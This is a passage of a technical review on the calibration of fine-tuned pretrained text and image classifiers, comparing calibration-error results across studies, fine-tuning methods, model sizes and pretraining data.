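| QNLI (inference) | 92.3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| RTE (inference) | 64.7 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| WNLI (inference) | 55.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Average | 81.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 |

The ECE on WNLI is low only because the classifier assigns low confidence to all its predictions. The task has two labels, so an accuracy of 56% is barely better than chance.

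Both studies fine-tuned RoBERTa on QQP, and in both it was right 91% of the time. Its ECE was 4.2 points in the GLUE study and 2.33 in Desai and Durrett's, or 3.09 on their development half. Fine-tuning settings or the choice of test examples could explain this difference of one or two points. The conclusions differ mainly because the studies used different baselines. Desai and Durrett compared RoBERTa with DA and ESIM, which had ECEs of 3.37 and 3.65 on QQP. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal had no classifier trained from scratch and compared RoBERTa with perfect calibration. Both conclusions can be true, since a classifier can be better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch and still be too overconfident to rely on.

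The two studies' results differ more out-of-domain. The average ECE in the GLUE study was 19.3 points, against 3.6 to 11.9 for RoBERTa in the earlier one. Some of this gap comes from very small test sets. The two highest errors, 40.0 and 35.2, are for classifiers tested on WNLI, whose test half has only a few dozen examples. The average over the other nine pairs of tasks is 15.2.

The tests were also harder, because Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal used each classifier on other tasks of the same type. Average accuracy was 53%, close to chance for tasks with two labels. In some pairs, such as training on QNLI and testing on MNLI, typical examples differed so much between the two tasks that a classifier could transfer almost nothing.

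The paraphrase tasks give the closest comparison. RoBERTa fine-tuned on QQP classified 86.7% of tweet pairs correctly in Desai and Durrett's test, with an ECE of 9.6 points. In the GLUE study, it classified 68.1% of the MRPC pairs, which come from news, correctly, with an ECE of 22.9 points. If both errors are overconfidence, as is usual on unfamiliar data, its average confidence was about 96% on the tweets and 91% on the news. Its confidence would then have been only about 5 points lower on the news, while its accuracy was almost 19 points lower.

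Correction helped only modestly on out-of-domain data. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE from 19.3 to 16.4 points, and averaging the predictions of two separately trained networks (an ensemble) lowered it to 16.6. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal also trained a single network to imitate a temperature-scaled ensemble, which avoids running two networks. The best version of this network had an average ECE of 15.5. The lowest average they reported was 14.4, for the ensemble with a further correction fitted to in-domain data.

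## What fine-tuning does to the pretrained model's uncertainty

RoBERTa fine-tuned on Quora questions has about four times as much calibration error on pairs of tweets as on new Quora questions. Either pretraining never gave it reliable probabilities for text like tweets, or fine-tuning made them less reliable. He, Chen and Zhu (2023) argue in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* that fine-tuning is the cause. They measured RoBERTa's calibration before fine-tuning, tracked its confidence during fine-tuning, and tried methods that keep the network closer to its pretrained state.

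### Predicting hidden words

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa has no output layer for judging paraphrases, so nobody can measure its calibration on that task. But it does assign probabilities to hidden words. He, Chen and Zhu hid words in seven sets of text, following BERT's recipe, and computed ECE by treating each word in the vocabulary as a label.

| Text | ECE, 15% of words hidden | ECE, 30% hidden | ECE, 50% hidden |
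|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 3.89 | 3.73 | 4.30 |
| SNLI | 2.99 | 3.65 | 5.80 |
| MNLI | 2.68 | 3.61 | 5.65 |
| QQP (Quora questions) | 4.23 | 4.74 | 6.19 |
| TwitterPPDB (tweets) | 7.52 | 8.45 | 10.12 |
| SWAG | 5.67 | 5.86 | 6.88 |
| HellaSWAG | 3.18 | 3.44 | 4.82 |

With 15% of the words hidden, as in pretraining, the calibration errors range from 2.7 to 7.5 points. Hiding half the words leaves the network much less context for each guess, but the errors rise by at most 3 points, so its confidence must fall nearly as fast as its accuracy.

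After fine-tuning, RoBERTa's ECE for labels was 2.2 points on SNLI, 2.4 on QQP and 1.4 on SWAG, lower than its ECE for hidden words on the same datasets. On text from a new source, however, label ECE rose to 10.1 points on TwitterPPDB and 8.8 on HellaSWAG, while word ECE was lower on HellaSWAG than on SWAG and lower on MNLI than on SNLI. But RoBERTa had learned to predict words from a broad mix of text and to judge paraphrases only from Quora, so tweets were much less new to it for word prediction than for judging paraphrases.

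### Fine-tuning on Quora questions

He, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned RoBERTa on QQP with the default settings of a popular software library and recorded its average confidence on new Quora pairs, tweets and Wikipedia text. Confidence rose on all three during training. It was highest on the Wikipedia text throughout, reaching nearly 100% after three epochs. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider for tweets than for Quora pairs.

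The tweets are better evidence than the encyclopedia passages, since each pair of tweets has a right label. The paper argues that the classifier ought to be unsure about an encyclopedia passage because it has no right label in a paraphrase task, but "not a paraphrase" is a defensible answer for a text that doesn't contain two matching questions.

Temperature scaling cannot correct the ordering of the classifier's confidence. With two labels, confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores, and dividing every gap by the same number leaves the larger gaps larger. A temperature high enough to make the classifier unsure about Wikipedia would also make it unsure about Quora questions. Stopping early doesn't help either, because confidence was already highest on Wikipedia early in training.

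The paper plots the network's representations of texts with t-SNE, a method that arranges long lists of numbers as points on a page so that similar lists tend to lie close together. Texts from different sources were easy to tell apart in the pretrained network but much harder to separate after fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. If the network represents a tweet much as it represents a Quora question, it will be about as confident on both. The plots fit this explanation, but t-SNE distorts distances, so they are weak evidence for it.

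### Methods that limit the change

If forgetting causes the overconfidence, then methods that reduce forgetting should improve calibration. He and colleagues tested five existing methods, which other researchers had designed to save memory or raise accuracy:

- Adapters are small extra modules placed between the layers of the network. Training changes only these and the output layer, and the pretrained weights stay frozen.
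- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also freezes the pretrained weights. It adds a correction to some of the weight matrices, formed by multiplying two much smaller matrices, and trains only those.
- Prefix tuning freezes the weights and trains a few extra vectors that each layer reads along with the text.
- Weight decay towards the pretrained weights changes every weight but adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖², on the squared distance between the current weights w and the pretrained weights w₀.
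- Mixout randomly resets a share of the weights to their pretrained values at each training step. The share that worked best here was 90%.

They also proposed a method of their own, which leaves the weights free but makes the network go on predicting hidden words while it learns the task. Written so that every term is a cost, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log q(y \mid x) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i \in M} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(w_i \mid u) \,\big\|\, p(w_i \mid u)\big) \;+\; \beta \, \| f(x) \|$$

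averaged over the training data. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label y of example x. In the second, u is a text with a set M of words hidden, p₀ is the pretrained network's probability distribution for hidden word i, and p is the current network's. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. The third term keeps the representation f(x) from growing large, and the authors found that it works much like temperature scaling. The numbers α and β set the weight of the last two terms.

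Copying the pretrained network's probabilities in this way is called distillation. If the pretrained network gave 60% to "dog" and 30% to "cat", the loss pushes the fine-tuned network towards those figures, whatever the original word was. The paper tests one version of the method that hides words in the task's own texts and predicts the originals, and another that uses Wikipedia text with distillation.

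The table gives RoBERTa's ECE after three epochs, averaged over five runs, without temperature scaling. SNLI, QQP and SWAG are in-domain, and the dataset to the right of each is its out-of-domain counterpart.

| Method | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.21 | 4.06 | 2.44 | 10.09 | 1.38 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.37 | 9.84 | 3.25 | 11.13 |
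| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.70 | 1.05 | 8.55 | 5.12 | 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68 | 1.53 | 1.46 | 8.02 | 4.20 | 5.76 |
| Decay towards pretrained weights | 1.71 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 8.01 | 1.29 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 5.75 | 0.78 | 7.52 |
| Joint loss, task text | 0.67 | 1.26 | 0.57 | 6.49 | 0.91 | 7.64 |
| Joint loss, Wikipedia text and distillation | 1.09 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 1.94 | 5.23 |

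The five existing methods lowered the out-of-domain error in 14 of 15 cases, though most of the improvements on the tweets were small. The joint loss with Wikipedia text cut the error on the tweets from 10.09 points to 1.27.

The main failure was on SWAG, where all three methods that freeze the pretrained weights raised the in-domain calibration error. LoRA raised it most, from 1.38 to 5.12, but halved the error on HellaSWAG. LoRA may have made the classifier less confident everywhere, which would help on HellaSWAG, where it was badly overconfident, and hurt on SWAG, where it was already well calibrated. Label smoothing also raised the error on SWAG and lowered it on HellaSWAG. Adapters don't fit this explanation, since they made calibration worse on both datasets.

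Several methods also lowered accuracy. LoRA lost 2.0 points on SNLI, 2.7 on QQP and 4.0 on SWAG, and prefix tuning lost about 3 points on each. Mixout lost 2.5 points on the tweets. The joint loss with Wikipedia text lowered in-domain accuracy by less than a point, but training took up to twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### The theory of feature distortion

Work on images gives a more precise version of the idea that fine-tuning damages what pretraining built. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the new output layer and leaves the pretrained network unchanged. "Features" here means the network's internal representations.

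A tiny network can show the mechanism. Suppose it should output the sum of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. Pretraining has already produced perfect feature weights, b₁ = b₂ = 1, but v is new and starts at 0. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1, and the network is then right on every input. Fine-tuning changes b₁ and v together. The update to b₁ is proportional to v and the update to v is proportional to b₁, so with very small steps b₁² − v² stays at 1. Training ends when v × b₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. b₂ doesn't change, because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. The network now computes x₁ + 0.79x₂. It fits the training data perfectly but underestimates the contribution of x₂ by about 21%, although the pretrained feature was exactly right.

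Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for networks with two linear layers, when the training data leave some directions of the input uncovered. Their lower bound on the out-of-domain error of fine-tuning holds throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid the problem. The bound is higher when the new output layer starts further from the best one, which suggests linear probing before fine-tuning. In the example, v would then start at 1, and fine-tuning would have nothing to correct.

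They then tested large image networks on ten pairs of training and test sources, such as sketches for training and photographs for testing.

| Method | Average accuracy in-domain (%) | Average accuracy out-of-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing, even when the out-of-domain test data was used to choose the learning rate and stopping point. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning changed the features of in-domain images about an eighth more than those of out-of-domain images. This modest difference is in the direction the theory predicts. The theory holds only under certain conditions, though, and fine-tuning beat linear probing when the in-domain and out-of-domain data were nearly alike or the pretrained features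 were poor.

All of these results are about accuracy. If accuracy falls on new data and confidence does not, calibration gets worse too. There is some evidence that this happens. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) compared ordinary models with models built to cope better with new data, after calibrating both in-domain. Out-of-domain, the ordinary model could be more confident than the other while being less accurate. The theory of feature distortion concerns squared errors in predicting a number and does not cover confidence.

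### Evidence for a causal link

The experiments on RoBERTa support the causal claim that changing the training method usually improved out-of-domain calibration, since the network, the data and the number of epochs stayed the same. As He and colleagues raised α, the weight on word prediction, the features stayed closer to the pretrained ones and ECE fell, until α was so large that accuracy suffered. It is much less clear that calibration improved because the network kept its calibrated word predictions.

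Calibrated word prediction and calibrated label prediction are different properties. The new output layer starts from random weights, so the pretrained network has no label probabilities to preserve. Across the six classification datasets, the rank correlation between word ECE and label ECE after ordinary fine-tuning is only about 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SWAG has the second-highest word ECE and the lowest label ECE. Six datasets are too few to settle whether good calibration on words carries over to labels, but they don't support the idea.

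Comparing the two versions of the joint loss is more informative. Both kept the representations of Wikipedia text easy to distinguish from those of tweets. But the version trained on the task's own text was more confident than the version trained on Wikipedia text, not only on Wikipedia text but also on text from books that neither had seen during fine-tuning. So keeping the representations of different sources distinct was not enough to produce sensible confidence. Varied text seems to have mattered more. With distillation in both versions, switching from task text to Wikipedia text lowered the ECE on tweets from 6.06 to 1.27. Even this comparison is confounded, because on QQP the Wikipedia version also put four times the weight on word prediction and used a different learning-rate schedule.

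Mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two examples with correspondingly blended labels, achieved similar improvements without trying to preserve anything from the pretrained network. In earlier RoBERTa results quoted by He and colleagues, its ECE was 1.37 on MNLI, 3.96 on TwitterPPDB and 1.86 on HellaSWAG. The joint loss with Wikipedia text had a much higher ECE on HellaSWAG, 5.23, though adding label smoothing reduced it to 1.62. Discouraging extreme confidence may therefore account for much of the benefit, whether or not the method stays close to the pretrained network.

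The size of the improvement also depends on how the authors tuned the method. They chose settings such as α and the share of hidden words using validation data from both domains, including labelled tweets. This tuning requires labelled tweets, and anyone who has them could instead fit a temperature to them, an alternative the study didn't test. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, a temperature fitted on in-domain data did about as well in-domain as the joint loss, but it left most of the error on the tweets and HellaSWAG uncorrected.

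In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), fine-tuned BERT-type text classifiers had an ECE of 19.5 to 22.6 points out-of-domain. Temperature scaling lowered this only to between 10 and 12 points when the temperature was fitted in-domain, but to 5.9 when it was fitted on labelled texts from the new domain.

### Preserved features without better calibration

Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so it should do well if preserving them is what matters for calibration. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) compared it with the other two procedures on image classifiers. The table gives the out-of-domain RMS calibration error in points.

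| Training data | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Linear probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| DomainNet sketches | 7.4 | 36.2 | 11.0 |
| Living-17 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 12.6 |

Fine-tuning was very poorly calibrated on the sketches, where its out-of-domain accuracy was also only 45%, against 80% for linear probing. On the other two datasets it had the lowest calibration error. Living-17 fits the theory least well, because linear probing followed by fine-tuning, which protects the features, had the highest out-of-domain accuracy there (82.6%, against 71.7% for fine-tuning alone) but the worst calibration.

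Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found something similar in RoBERTa. Linear probing before fine-tuning did reduce the change in the features. It also made the weights of the output layer about 40 times larger on RTE, an inference dataset, and larger output weights mean larger scores and higher confidence. They measured ECE on RTE before and after temperature scaling:

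| Method | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 21.16 | 5.13 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 21.72 | 5.48 |
| LoRA | 11.92 | 6.17 |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 18.14 | 5.72 |

Before temperature scaling, LoRA led ordinary fine-tuning by nine points. Afterwards all four methods were within about a point of each other, which suggests that on this dataset they differed mainly in the size of their scores. Tomihari and Sato attribute the poor calibration to large output weights, but their figures only partly fit this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning left the output weights at about their initial size and was just as badly calibrated as the method that enlarged them. The scores also depend on the features, which can grow even if the output weights do not.

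*Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) also traces the damage to the scores. When an image classifier was fine-tuned on some of the classes it already knew, its accuracy on the remaining classes fell sharply. The features for those remaining classes had often improved, but their scores were on a different scale from those of the fine-tuned classes. A correction applied after training restored much of the accuracy. "Calibration" here means putting the two groups of classes on a common scale, so the study is only indirect evidence about confidence. It does show that a network can lose accuracy on some classes even when its features still contain the information needed to recognize them.

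### Recent tests in larger language models

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the forgetting explanation in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*. They taught Qwen3-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion weights, facts about 200 invented authors. Then they asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had it state its confidence from 0 to 100. They evaluated the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

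| Method | Accuracy on the new facts (%) | Average change on four general tests (points) | Change in Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | +14.9 |
| Penalty on distance from pretrained weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | +13.6 |
| Loss-adaptive learning rate | 83.3 | +0.1 | +9.1 |

The last method, the paper's own, is an adaptive learning rate. It takes smaller steps when the loss is high, because the forgetting one step can cause is provably limited by the learning rate times the square root of the loss. This almost fully preserved the model's general abilities, but the Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. LoRA and the weight penalty, which had helped RoBERTa, made almost no difference to the Brier score. The Brier score also rises when answers become less accurate, and ordinary fine-tuning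 lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.9 points. With the adaptive learning rate, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, so most of the 9.1-point rise probably reflects worse confidence estimates.

Preserving a model's abilities during fine-tuning may be easier than preserving its calibration. However, a confidence level stated in a model's output differs from a classifier's probability, so a result for one may not hold for the other.

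In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different reference point, a copy of the model saved early in fine-tuning. They found that ECE reaches its minimum around then and rises afterward, while accuracy barely improves. Their method continues training with penalties for moving away from the copy's predictions and from the class structure in its features. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this cut the ECE of Llama3-8B from 17.24 to 3.60 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Using a copy saved later in training, which had better accuracy but worse calibration, reduced ECE only to 9.71. The benefit was also smaller on unfamiliar data. When the model was fine-tuned on easier science questions and tested on CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, the method cut ECE from 25.42 to 12.48.

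The baseline of 17.24 already used LoRA, so freezing the pretrained weights had not prevented the overconfidence. The method also lowered an image network's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 3.36 to 0.54. That network was apparently trained from scratch, since its accuracy was 94.6%, and Kumar and colleagues cite 94% for the same design without pretraining and 98% with it. If so, the method does not need pretrained features to work, and the more general problem is training for too long after the predictions are already good.

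Other recent work disputes that fine-tuning changes much. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) measured the correlation between a language model's confidence and its accuracy. The correlation was about 0.8 on science tasks and poor on commonsense tasks, both before and after supervised fine-tuning. Correlation is a weaker property than calibration, because adding ten points to every confidence value would not change it.

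*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the language models in its experiments tended to become overconfident when the fine-tuning data matched what they already knew. This result fits the earlier account of cross-entropy, which rewards extra confidence on examples a model already gets right. It is hard to reconcile with forgetting as the cause of overconfidence, because familiar examples should require the least change to pretrained knowledge.

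## How model size, pretraining data and distance from the new task matter

Most of the evidence so far comes from two text networks, BERT and RoBERTa, and a few image networks. Pretrained networks range from a few million weights to hundreds of millions and are trained on very different amounts and kinds of data. Later studies compared many of them to see which make well-calibrated classifiers. The pretraining data may also have little in common with the new task, which could reduce the benefit of pretraining.

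### Small and large BERT models

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in 2017 that larger networks trained from scratch were worse calibrated. Dan and Roth tested whether the same is true of pretrained networks. They fine-tuned five versions of BERT, with 2 to 12 layers and 4 million to 110 million weights. They also fine-tuned ALBERT, which has 12 layers like BERT-base, the standard version, but reuses its weights in every layer, so it has only 12 million weights. Each result is an average over five runs.

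In-domain, small networks were about as well calibrated as large ones. The 2-layer version had a lower ECE than BERT-base on four of six tasks before temperature scaling and on three of six after it, although it was 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate. Some of these comparisons are noisy. For example, the grammaticality test set has only 532 sentences, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier could show a calibration error of about two points by chance.

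The gap appeared on new sources of text. The table shows results for the networks fine-tuned on SNLI, tested first on new SNLI pairs and then on MNLI.

| Network | Accuracy on SNLI (%) | ECE on SNLI | Accuracy on MNLI (%) | ECE on MNLI | ECE on MNLI, temperature scaling | ECE on MNLI, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 82.1 | 2.61 | 47.7 | 19.64 | 18.34 | 3.65 |
| 4 layers, narrow | 86.7 | 3.64 | 56.6 | 15.61 | 12.92 | 6.17 |
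| 4 layers, wide | 87.2 | 3.63 | 57.6 | 14.55 | 11.16 | 6.82 |
| 8 layers | 88.7 | 4.46 | 63.1 | 15.43 | 9.38 | 6.91 |
| ALBERT (12 layers) | 89.1 | 0.86 | 67.1 | 8.36 | 8.13 | 4.18 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 89.3 | 2.70 | 69.9 | 7.25 | 4.06 | 4.98 |

The 2-layer network's calibration error on MNLI was 2.7 times BERT-base's. If all of that error is overconfidence, moving from SNLI to MNLI lowered average confidence by about 17 points for the 2-layer network and 15 for BERT-base. Accuracy fell by 34 and 19 points, respectively. So the 2-layer network's confidence fell slightly more than BERT-base's on unfamiliar text, but its accuracy fell much more.

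ALBERT's results suggest that the number of weights is not what matters. It has about a ninth of BERT-base's weights, but it was nearly as accurate on MNLI and its ECE was only 1.1 points higher.

Model size made much less difference when networks fine-tuned on Quora questions were tested on tweets. Every network had an accuracy between 86% and 87.4% and an ECE between 7.6 and 10.0 points. The small networks were badly calibrated out-of-domain mainly where they were also much less accurate.

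A temperature fitted on SNLI nearly halved BERT-base's calibration error on MNLI but hardly changed that of the 2-layer network, which had little overconfidence on SNLI to correct. Label smoothing worked much better for small networks. It cut the 2-layer network's ECE on MNLI to 3.65, lower than BERT-base's 4.98, and raised its accuracy by nearly 9 points. The advantage of large networks therefore depends partly on the training method.

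### Larger networks in text and images

Dan and Roth's largest network was BERT-base. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) also tested larger networks in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned five pretrained networks (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, ELECTRA and DeBERTa), each in a base version with 109 to 140 million weights and a large version with 335 to 350 million. The tasks were natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and sentiment classification, which used film reviews for training and restaurant reviews as out-of-domain data.

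The large versions were more accurate than the base versions both in-domain and out-of-domain. They were usually slightly worse calibrated in-domain and better calibrated out-of-domain, which matches Dan and Roth's results. The exception was commonsense reasoning, where they were significantly better calibrated in-domain too. Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more aware of their uncertainty when reasoning, but this mostly restates the result. The older classifiers in Desai and Durrett's experiments had low accuracy and poor calibration on SWAG, the commonsense dataset, so a more capable network may simply have more room to improve there.

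Image classifiers follow a similar pattern. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 of them from 16 families, each a single design in several sizes. Most were pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Within most families, the larger members were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs but had a slightly higher ECE. On photographs severely damaged by blur, pixelation or compression, the larger members of most families were better calibrated.

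Larger models were only slightly worse calibrated in-domain. One large ResNet had an ECE 0.9 points higher than a small one from the same family, but its error rate was 8 percentage points lower. Minderer and colleagues compared the total cost of using each network when the least confident cases can be sent to a human at a fixed cost. The larger network was cheaper at every mistake cost they tested, as long as no more than 70% of cases went to a human.

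The direction of the in-domain trend depends on how ECE is measured. The more accurate ResNets in this family had higher ECE with 15 or 100 bins, but lower ECE with 5,000 bins of eight photographs each, because noise in such small bins inflates ECE more for less accurate networks. Small in-domain differences in ECE are therefore weak evidence that larger pretrained networks are worse calibrated.

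The out-of-domain benefit of size is better supported. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 image networks with 3 million to 600 million weights. Each network trained on several kinds of image and was tested on another. On one dataset, for example, it learned to recognise seven kinds of object in photographs, cartoons and sketches, and was tested on paintings. Out-of-domain ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, so each doubling in size reduced it by roughly the same amount.

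The VGG, MLP-Mixer and EfficientNet families did not follow the trend. In the first two, extra weights had not produced a better pretrained network. The VGG models, an old design, have 133 to 144 million weights but classified only 69% to 72% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while a ResNet with 26 million weights classified 76% correctly. The larger of the two MLP-Mixers had more than three times as many weights as the smaller one but was less accurate on ImageNet, at 72% against 77%. Naganuma and colleagues suspect that EfficientNets are too closely fitted to ImageNet, because an automatic search chose their design to maximise accuracy on it.

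The trend also did not hold for CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and their captions that can classify images without fine-tuning. Naganuma and colleagues tested three versions without fine-tuning, and calibration got worse with size.

Most of the fine-tuned text and image networks in these studies thus follow the pattern of slightly worse calibration in-domain and better calibration out-of-domain. But the larger networks are also more accurate in nearly all of the studies, so these results cannot show that adding weights alone improves calibration.

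### Size without pretraining

Separating the effects of size and pretraining on the calibration of large pretrained networks requires comparing networks of the same size with and without pretraining. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 classifiers for eight image tasks, some from random weights and others from large pretrained networks. For every task, they also tested on images from a different source, such as another hospital, scanner or part of the world.

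Among the classifiers trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated, as in 2017. Roschewitz and colleagues compared one of these, an image transformer called ViT-B, with the same network initialized from DINOv2, which was pretrained on unlabeled photographs. The pretrained version was better calibrated, and they concluded that pretraining, not size, explained the difference.

This comparison is close to the experiment missing from the earlier studies. It rules out size as the explanation for that pair, but it does not separate calibration from accuracy, because the classifiers that started from pretrained networks were generally more accurate too. The comparison also used the version of each scratch-trained network with the highest accuracy on held-out data, and a version saved earlier in training might have been better calibrated.

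### The amount and kind of pretraining

In Desai and Durrett's experiments, RoBERTa had a lower in-domain ECE than BERT on all three tasks. Xiao and colleagues report that RoBERTa was pretrained on 161 gigabytes of text and BERT on 16. In their tests of five base models, BERT had the highest in-domain ECE on every task, and the other four were each pretrained on at least 85 gigabytes. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a larger pretraining corpus may improve calibration.

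XLNet, ELECTRA and RoBERTa all learned from 161 gigabytes of text, but their calibration differed. XLNet's ECE rose the most out-of-domain, and ELECTRA's was the lowest or close to the lowest in every test. The models are similar in size but had different pretraining tasks. RoBERTa predicts hidden words, XLNet predicts words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to spot words that a small helper network has replaced.

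Xiao and colleagues think ELECTRA may do well because it learns from every word in the text, not only the hidden ones, and because its input never contains the mask marker, which does not occur in ordinary text. They did not test this. Pretraining is expensive, so they used existing networks and could not change the corpus or the pretraining task while holding everything else fixed.

Minderer and colleagues tested BiT, a family of ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million labelled images. After temperature scaling, one small model's ECE was 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points respectively, so a dataset more than 200 times as large made no difference. A larger model's ECE was 2.72, 3.11 and 2.36 points. The researchers also varied the number of pretraining images while keeping the number of training steps fixed, and found no significant effect on calibration. When they varied the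 number of steps instead, the networks trained for longer were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

Naganuma and colleagues seem to contradict this. They compared networks of the same design pretrained on 1.4 million images and on 12 to 14 million, and the larger datasets usually lowered ECE. The test data may explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues tested on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which resemble the fine-tuning data, while Naganuma and colleagues tested on out-of-domain data. More pretraining data raised accuracy in both studies. On out-of-domain data, more accurate networks also tended to be better calibrated, so the extra pretraining data could improve calibration there by raising accuracy.

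Naganuma and colleagues also did not apply temperature scaling, so their results include differences in score size that a single temperature might have removed. Some of their EfficientNets had learned from an extra 300 million unlabelled images, but this did not consistently improve calibration.

Minderer and colleagues found that calibration differed more between model designs than between amounts of data, and they suggest that design is a major influence on it. ViT and MLP-Mixer, which do not rely on the convolutions that ResNets use to scan an image in small patches, were among the best calibrated models on both ordinary photographs and out-of-domain images. However, MLP-Mixers did poorly in Naganuma and colleagues' study, so a good design does not guarantee good calibration.

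The labels used in pretraining may matter too. Minderer and colleagues found that networks pretrained without labels, or on the hashtags of social media pictures, were worse calibrated than ResNets of the same accuracy pretrained on proper labels. Pretraining without labels can still help, since DINOv2 learned that way and gave better calibration than training from scratch.

Pretraining also affects how well ensembles work. Xiao and colleagues averaged the predictions of five fine-tuned copies of each text network and found that this improved calibration less than temperature scaling did. They suspect the copies made similar mistakes because they started from the same pretrained weights. Roschewitz and colleagues had better results with images. They averaged three classifiers drawn at random from a pool that started from several different pretrained networks, and these ensembles were better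 calibrated out-of-domain than single classifiers. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different tasks, but it fits Xiao and colleagues' explanation.

### Distance between pretraining and the new task

The new task can also differ from the pretraining data, even when the test data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. For example, a hospital might take a network pretrained on holiday photographs, fine-tune it on X-rays, and use it only on X-rays from the same machine.

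Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika found that pretraining improves calibration. Mohta and Raffel (2021), in *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, showed that this benefit shrinks when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks come from different domains. One likely reason is that features learned from unrelated data are less useful for the new task, so fine-tuning has to change more of them and the classifier ends up closer to one trained from scratch.

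Some distance between the pretraining data and the new task seems harmless, since Hendrycks and colleagues found nearly the same improvement after pretraining on scenes as on ImageNet. But both datasets consist of everyday photographs, so they differ only modestly in subject.

Dan and Roth's results are weak evidence that distance matters for text. When they fine-tuned and tested BERT-base on the same source, it was about equally accurate on Quora questions (89.5%) and tweets (88.8%), but its ECE was 1.5 points on the questions and 5.7 on the tweets. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, which are closer to questions in full sentences than to tweets. However, Dan and Roth used nearly eight times as many training pairs from Quora as from Twitter, which could also explain the difference. They also had no classifiers trained from scratch for comparison, so their figures cannot show whether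 pretraining helped less on tweets.

Medical images differ more from the photographs used in pretraining. Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on microscope images of tissue from several hospitals and tested them on images from another. Every network was more than 90% accurate and had an ECE near zero. The difference from the pretraining data did no visible harm, but the task was too easy to reveal much about its effect.

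Four of the eight tasks in Roschewitz and colleagues' study were medical: judging breast density from mammograms, separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays, grading diabetic eye disease, and classifying tissue samples. Classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained networks were better calibrated out-of-domain than classifiers trained from scratch, even when the scratch-trained ones had a strong correction applied after training. Pretraining can therefore still help calibration on specialised images. This is consistent with Mohta and Raffel, who found a smaller benefit, but the study does not measure how quickly the benefit shrinks. Its results for the medical tasks also average over five pretrained networks, one of which had learned from biomedical images, so they mix nearby and distant pretraining.

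Roschewitz and colleagues also improved calibration on images from a new source without using any labelled examples from it. Before fitting the temperature, they added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out data, about one for every ten held-out images. They gave each texture a target that spread probability equally over all the labels, so the fitted temperature also made the classifier less confident about images it had no basis for judging.

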